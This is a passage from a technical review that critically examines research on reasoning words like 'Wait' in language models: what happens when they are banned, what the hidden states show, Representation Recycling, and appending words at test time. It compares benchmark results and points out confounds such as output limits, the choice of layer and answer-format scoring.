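The output limit probably explains some of Ding and colleagues' result. Liu and colleagues gave the same model a limit of about 32,000 tokens on AIME 2024. It used 16,416 tokens on average and scored 31.7%, compared with 21.8% in Ding and colleagues' test. A tight limit favours banning the words, because the shorter traces it produces are more likely to finish. But Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and still found little loss in RL-trained models. Nobody has tested the same ban under several limits.

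The difference in word lists is a more likely explanation for the conflicting results. "So", "Let" and "Therefore" are thinking tokens, but none of them is on the lists of words that other researchers banned with little harm. Perhaps a model can do without "Wait" but not without ordinary connectives.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, came close to testing this. They measured which words each model favoured at the start of a new paragraph, and whether each word was more likely in traces that ended correctly or incorrectly. For Qwen-32B, "I", "Therefore", "The", "Let" and "First" were associated with correct answers, and "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If" with wrong ones. Banning the first group lowered average accuracy over three benchmarks from 81.0% to 80.2%, while banning the second group instead lowered it to 77.3%.

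This is the opposite of what the word-list explanation predicts. Banning "The" and "I" is also a fairer control than banning random tokens, because both words are common, and it did little damage. For this model, the result supports a special role for reflection words, but not for thinking tokens in general.

The results for the other two models are less clear. QwQ-32B also fell further under the second ban (from 74.7% to 70.1%) than under the first (to 73.2%), but only one of the words in its second group ("This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively") is a reflection word. The other model, s1.1-32B, which was fine-tuned on about 1,000 traces, improved from 70.2% to 74.9% without "Therefore", "So", "First", "Now" and "Thus". The differences have no error margins, and Qwen-32B did slightly better with all ten words banned (78.5%) than with only the second five.

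Kim and colleagues found further evidence against the word-list explanation. They banned nine words that often accompany expressions of doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check". The list contains none of the usual connectives, but accuracy still fell by around 10% in Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B.

The remaining possible explanations are model size and training, and Wang and colleagues favour training. They suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they imitated, so removing the words that maintain this structure disrupts the reasoning. Their main comparison is within the Qwen3 series, where the only RL-trained model is also the largest, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of training and size. Before the words were banned, Qwen3-32B scored lower on AIME 2025 than the 4B, 8B and 14B models; afterwards,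 the four models ranked in order of size. Some of the apparent contrast may therefore come from the largest model's unusually low starting score.

Results from other papers suggest that size is not the main factor. Kim and colleagues found a clear loss in a distilled model with 32 billion parameters. In Liu and colleagues' near-total ban, the distilled models' losses on AIME 2024 did not shrink with size (3.4, 3.7 and 4.1 points), while the two RL-trained models lost 1.6 points each. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is fairly clean but small, since the distilled model lost 10 answers out of 240 and the RL-trained model lost 4.

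Training is therefore the best-supported explanation, particularly on hard problems. It would also fit the original result, since five of the six reasoning models that Qian and colleagues studied are distilled. The main evidence against it comes from QwQ-32B, which lost almost 5 points when Hwang and colleagues banned five words but held up when Wang and colleagues banned many more. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply one word list to distilled and RL-trained models of the same size, under the same output limit.

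### What "Wait" does

Even when banning a word hurts performance, the word itself may not have been helping. "Wait" might cause the model to revise its reasoning, or it might be the usual marker of a revision that the model would have made anyway.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, 2025) looked for the origin of this behaviour in the hidden states just before the word. They studied Llama-8B and its base model with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks both models' hidden states into a shared set of simpler components called features. Out of 32,768 features at a middle layer, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" as the next token and the 50 that most lowered it. They then added individual features to the model's hidden states while it continued a solution, a technique called steering.

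Some features made the model return to its first approach, recall loosely related facts or double-check a possibility, while others sent it into loops of "I don't know". Many of the most distinctive patterns came from features that lower the probability of "wait", so the model can restart or express doubt without a push towards the word. Features that raise the probability did not reliably produce useful reflection and often just produced strings of "wait wait wait".

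This counts against the idea that the word itself produces the benefit, but the evidence is limited. The examples come from one prompt, about finding three primes that add up to 100. Troitskii and colleagues also kept steering for up to 200 tokens, so they did not isolate the effect of the state before "wait". When they steered with four features on 100 MATH500 problems, responses became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% for three of the features, close to the original 81%, and fell to 61% for the fourth. These results do not show that more reflective behaviour improves accuracy.

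Hwang and colleagues studied when "wait" is useful. They cut traces off at successive points, asked the model for its answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct one. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually jumped instead of rising smoothly. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink, because the model is still looking for the answer. A "wait" after the jump is a recall, because the model is usually rechecking an answer it has found.

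This distinction may explain how a ban can save tokens without hurting performance much. Removing recalls mostly removes redundant checks, whereas removing rethinks could stop the model from finding the answer. The distinction also suggests that the same word is more useful in some models than in others. The lightly trained s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as Qwen-32B, but a rethink in Qwen-32B was about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the answer's probability. If the word itself caused these rises, s1.1-32B should have gained more from writing it more often.

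Hwang and colleagues describe these analyses as correlational. A rethink comes before the jump by definition, so its position alone cannot show that it caused the jump. At the start of a paragraph, Qwen-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 26% in incorrect traces and 15% in correct ones. This difference doesn't show that the word does harm, because hard problems make both hesitation and wrong answers more likely.

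Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for why stated doubt would matter more than the word used. They argue that a model may have an internal sense that its reasoning has gone wrong, but that later steps cannot use this until the model writes it down, because each new token depends only on the text so far. This overstates the barrier, because later positions can draw directly on the hidden states the model computes from that text, so unwritten doubt can also have an effect. Writing the doubt down could still help by making the model more likely to check its reasoning next. Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional statements of doubt eventually remove uncertainty about the answer, but they assume that each statement reduces it by at least a fixed amount, which is the point in dispute.

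Kim and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They took failed solutions from two base models, cut them off at various points, and inserted a short expression of doubt without saying what was wrong. This recovered around 15% of the failures. When they kept 90% of the failed solution and let the model continue without the insertion, it recovered almost none. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked nearly as well as "Wait, is that correct?", which suggests that the choice of word matters little. They did not try inserting a neutral sentence, so some of the gain might come from the interruption rather than the doubt.

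Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the doubt itself, since a model can reword it when certain words are banned. They told each model to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 correct solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on AIME24 fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for Qwen-32B and from 50.0% to 30.0% for Qwen-7B. These drops are far larger than those from banning words, as one would expect if the doubt matters more than its wording. But the fine-tuning may also have taught the models to write shorter solutions or stop earlier. Kim and colleagues do not report a comparison with models fine-tuned on 800 of their own ordinary solutions, which would show how much of the loss came from removing doubt.

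## Two methods that use thinking tokens to improve accuracy

Qian and colleagues also used thinking tokens in two methods meant to raise accuracy without further training. Representation Recycling (RR) adds a little computation whenever the model writes a thinking token. Thinking Token based Test-time Scaling (TTTS) adds a thinking token to keep the model reasoning when it would otherwise stop.

### Representation Recycling

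A model normally passes each token through every layer once. Let h_ℓ be the hidden state that layer ℓ produces (the subscript now counts layers, not tokens), and let TF_ℓ be the computation inside that layer. For a model with L layers,

h_ℓ = TF_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), for ℓ = 1, …, L

RR picks one layer, ℓ*, and feeds its output back into it:

h′_{ℓ*} = TF_{ℓ*}(h_{ℓ*})

The later layers then continue from the modified state:

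h′_ℓ = TF_ℓ(h′_{ℓ−1}), for ℓ > ℓ*

The HSIC score cannot be used to decide when to run RR on a new problem, because computing it requires a reference solution, which is not available. Qian and colleagues instead collected the words found at peaks on MATH training problems and ran RR whenever the model wrote one of them.

Suppose ℓ* is 20 in Llama-8B, which has 32 layers, and the model has just written "So".

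1. The token "So" goes through layers 1 to 20 as usual, which gives h_20.
2. Layer 20 processes h_20 a second time, which gives h′_20.
3. Layers 21 to 32 process h′_20, and the model predicts the next token from the result.
4. If the next token is not on the list, it goes through each layer once. Its later layers can still draw on the modified states at "So", so the change can affect the rest of the trace.

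RR modifies slightly different states from the ones that had high scores. Qian and colleagues measured peaks in the last layer, but they repeat a middle or late layer. A peak at "So" is also measured in the state from which the model predicts "So", whereas the walk-through modifies the state one position later, after "So" has appeared. Qian and colleagues do not specify which position they use. Re-running the earlier state would match the peaks better, but the model might then predict a different word.

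Many of the recycled tokens are probably not peaks. Qwen-7B averaged only 2.6 peaks in about 500 tokens, and its most common peak words included "The" and "and". If RR's word list includes those words, RR runs far more often than peaks occur. The paper gives a filtered list of 15 words for TTTS but does not say whether RR uses it.

### How large the recycling gain is

Qian and colleagues tested RR on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B at temperature 0, using the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 and AIME24. They report that RR improved accuracy on all three. They show the accuracies only in a chart, and the only figure in the text is a relative gain of 20% for Llama-8B on AIME24.

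AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the number of extra correct answers in a 20% relative gain depends on how many the original model solved. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, measured the same model at 35.7%, or about 11 problems. The gain is therefore probably about two problems, or 7 percentage points.

A gain of that size could easily be chance. Ringel and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem and reported a standard error of 0.78 points for their average. If they calculated this across complete runs, the standard deviation is about 6 points for a single run and about 9 points for the difference between two single runs. Temperature 0 doesn't remove this problem, because a small change to one hidden state can alter the rest of the trace, just as banning a word can.

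The improvement on every benchmark is better evidence than the AIME24 figure alone. If RR had no effect, all six comparisons (two models on three benchmarks) would favour it by chance about one time in 64. But Qian and colleagues chose the layer ℓ* "empirically" and do not say on which problems. If they tried several layers on the test benchmarks and kept the best, RR would tend to look helpful even if it did nothing. In the NeurIPS version, they answer "Yes" to a checklist question about error bars but give none in the text for either method.

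### Repeating layers without thinking tokens

The paper reports no test of RR at other words. Recycling at random positions, or at common words that rarely appear at peaks, would show whether thinking tokens are a good place for the extra computation. A more direct test would compare recycling at a "So" that is a peak with recycling at a "So" that isn't, using problems with known solutions so that researchers can compute the scores.

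Other researchers have repeated layers without singling out thinking tokens. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) re-applies a chosen range of layers without changing the model's weights, and blends the results to keep the hidden state stable. It reports "modest but consistent accuracy gains" on several benchmarks. If that is right, MI peaks aren't needed to explain a small improvement from RR.

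Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, had less success repeating a block of layers for every token in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, which gave each token 45 layer passes instead of 36. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH500 (p = 0.74), but neither gain was statistically significant. They chose the block by how well the model predicted held-out reasoning text, so benchmark scores could not influence the choice. They also cite earlier work which found that repeating layers carelessly usually hurts performance.

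Given these results, extra computation in general is a weak explanation for RR's gains. Sukthanker and Cameron added 25% more computation to every token and gained little. RR adds only about 3%, one extra layer pass on top of 32, and only at listed words. Either the choice of words makes the extra pass unusually effective, or the gains come from chance and the choice of layer. Nobody has compared recycling at thinking tokens with recycling at other tokens in the same model, but chance is the more likely explanation for the AIME24 result.

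### Thinking Token based Test-time Scaling

Test-time scaling means improving a model's answers by letting it use more computation when it answers. TTTS does this when the model finishes its output with some of its token budget left. It appends one of the 15 words on the filtered list, such as "So", "Hmm" or "Wait", and the model continues from there. The paper does not explain how TTTS chooses the word, or whether it appends another if the model stops again.

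TTTS is a variant of budget forcing, which became known through the s1 model in January 2025. When s1 generates the marker that ends its reasoning, budget forcing removes the marker and appends "Wait". It can also cut reasoning short by inserting the marker once the model reaches a limit. TTTS uses a longer list of words and adds them to the end of the model's "initial output", which may already include a final answer.

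Qian and colleagues tested TTTS only on Llama-8B. They compared it with the original model at increasing token budgets, again showing the accuracies only in a chart:

| Benchmark | Original model | With TTTS |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Levels off after 1,024 tokens | Keeps improving and stays ahead |
| MATH500 | Lower at the same budgets | Higher at the same budgets |
| AIME24 | Levels off at around 3,000 tokens | Slightly behind at some budgets, ahead beyond 6,144 |

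The budget in these comparisons is the maximum number of tokens the model can generate. A model that finishes most GSM8K problems within 1,024 tokens doesn't need a larger budget, so its accuracy has to level off. TTTS makes the model use the remaining tokens. With the same 4,096-token budget, the versions with and without TTTS may therefore use very different amounts of computation.

Sukthanker and Cameron require layer repetition to beat the best alternative use of the same computation, and that standard would be fairer here too. For TTTS, one alternative is to let the original model solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. Qian and colleagues do not report that comparison.

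The AIME24 result is harder to interpret. TTTS can only act on a response that has ended, so it cannot help when a small reasoning model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit, as often happens on hard problems. When the model does stop, continuing might correct a wrong answer, but it might also replace a right one or use up the budget before the model restates its answer. That could explain why TTTS falls behind at some budgets.

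### Whether the appended word matters

The most useful comparison comes from Ringel and colleagues because it includes both models on which Qian and colleagues tested RR. They let each model reason for up to 9,216 tokens and forced it to continue up to three times by appending either a single word or the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again". They also trained a new token to append, starting with a copy of the model's internal vector for "Wait" and adjusting only that copy by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over repeated samples.

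| Model and benchmark | No forcing | Critique | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| Llama-8B, MATH500 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 81.9 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-8B, AIME24 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
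| Qwen-7B, AIME24 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |

Qian and colleagues report credible gains from TTTS on GSM8K and MATH500. With Llama-8B, appending "Wait" or "Hmm" raised accuracy by more than 6 points on both benchmarks, with standard errors below half a point. On AIME24, the gain from "Wait" was 2.7 points, which is less than one problem in 30.

The choice of word also matters. The instruction to critique the previous step also forces the model to continue, but it barely improved accuracy. "Alternatively" helped much less than "Hmm" or "Wait", and it is the only one of the three words that is not on the TTTS list. This fits the idea that thinking tokens are special, but three words are too few to establish it. All three are reflection words, and Ringel and colleagues did not test "So", "Let" or "To", or a neutral word such as "The". The model may also have written more after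 "Wait" than after the critique instruction, so the gain could still come from the extra tokens.

MI peaks do not easily explain the trained token's results. The token never occurs in a model's ordinary traces, so it cannot have been a peak word there, yet it did better than "Wait" in five of the six rows. The gain in accuracy may depend on how well a token prompts a useful second look, whether or not the token is connected with peaks.

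Some apparent gains also come from formatting. Ringel and colleagues first scored answers with a program that looks for the final answer in a fixed format, then had a language model check the answers that the program could not read. For Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, forcing "Wait" seemed to lower accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9% when only the program scored answers, but to raise it from 78.1% to 80.1% with the second check. The second check also reduced the trained token's lead over no forcing from 15 points to 6. Qian and colleagues used an automatic scoring framework and do not discuss formatting, so their curves may partly reflect how often the model states its answer in a form the framework can read.

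Larger models seem to gain less. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) appended "Wait" after complete responses to AIME 2024 problems, which is close to what TTTS does. Qwen-32B scored 77.8% before the first "Wait" and had the same score after the first and second. After the first, it kept the same answer about 99% of the time. The s1 model improved after the fourth "Wait" and got worse after the fifth, because it switched between right and wrong answers to the same problems. Wu concludes that appending "Wait" offers no reliable benefit unless something else indicates when to stop.

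Wu also examined why accuracy rises with the token budget in tests of s1. Tightening the length limit lowered accuracy in all four models on which Wu could enforce one, including two not trained on long reasoning traces. Accuracy can therefore rise with the budget solely because fewer answers are cut off. For TTTS, only the gap between its accuracy curve and the original model's is evidence for the method.

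Training can also remove the benefit of continuing. *Budget Internalization* (2026) took a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained to reason within a budget of about 4,000 tokens, discarded its final answer, and appended "Wait" to make it continue the same trace. The model had plenty of room to continue and used more tokens, but its accuracy did not start rising again with more reasoning.

Even if TTTS were fully successful, its gains would be little evidence about MI peaks. TTTS appends "Wait" after a state from which the model predicted that it should stop, so it reproduces the word without the state that had the high score. To connect the gains to the peaks, researchers would need to score the states before and after each appended word and check whether higher-scoring continuations correct more answers than lower-scoring ones of equal length.
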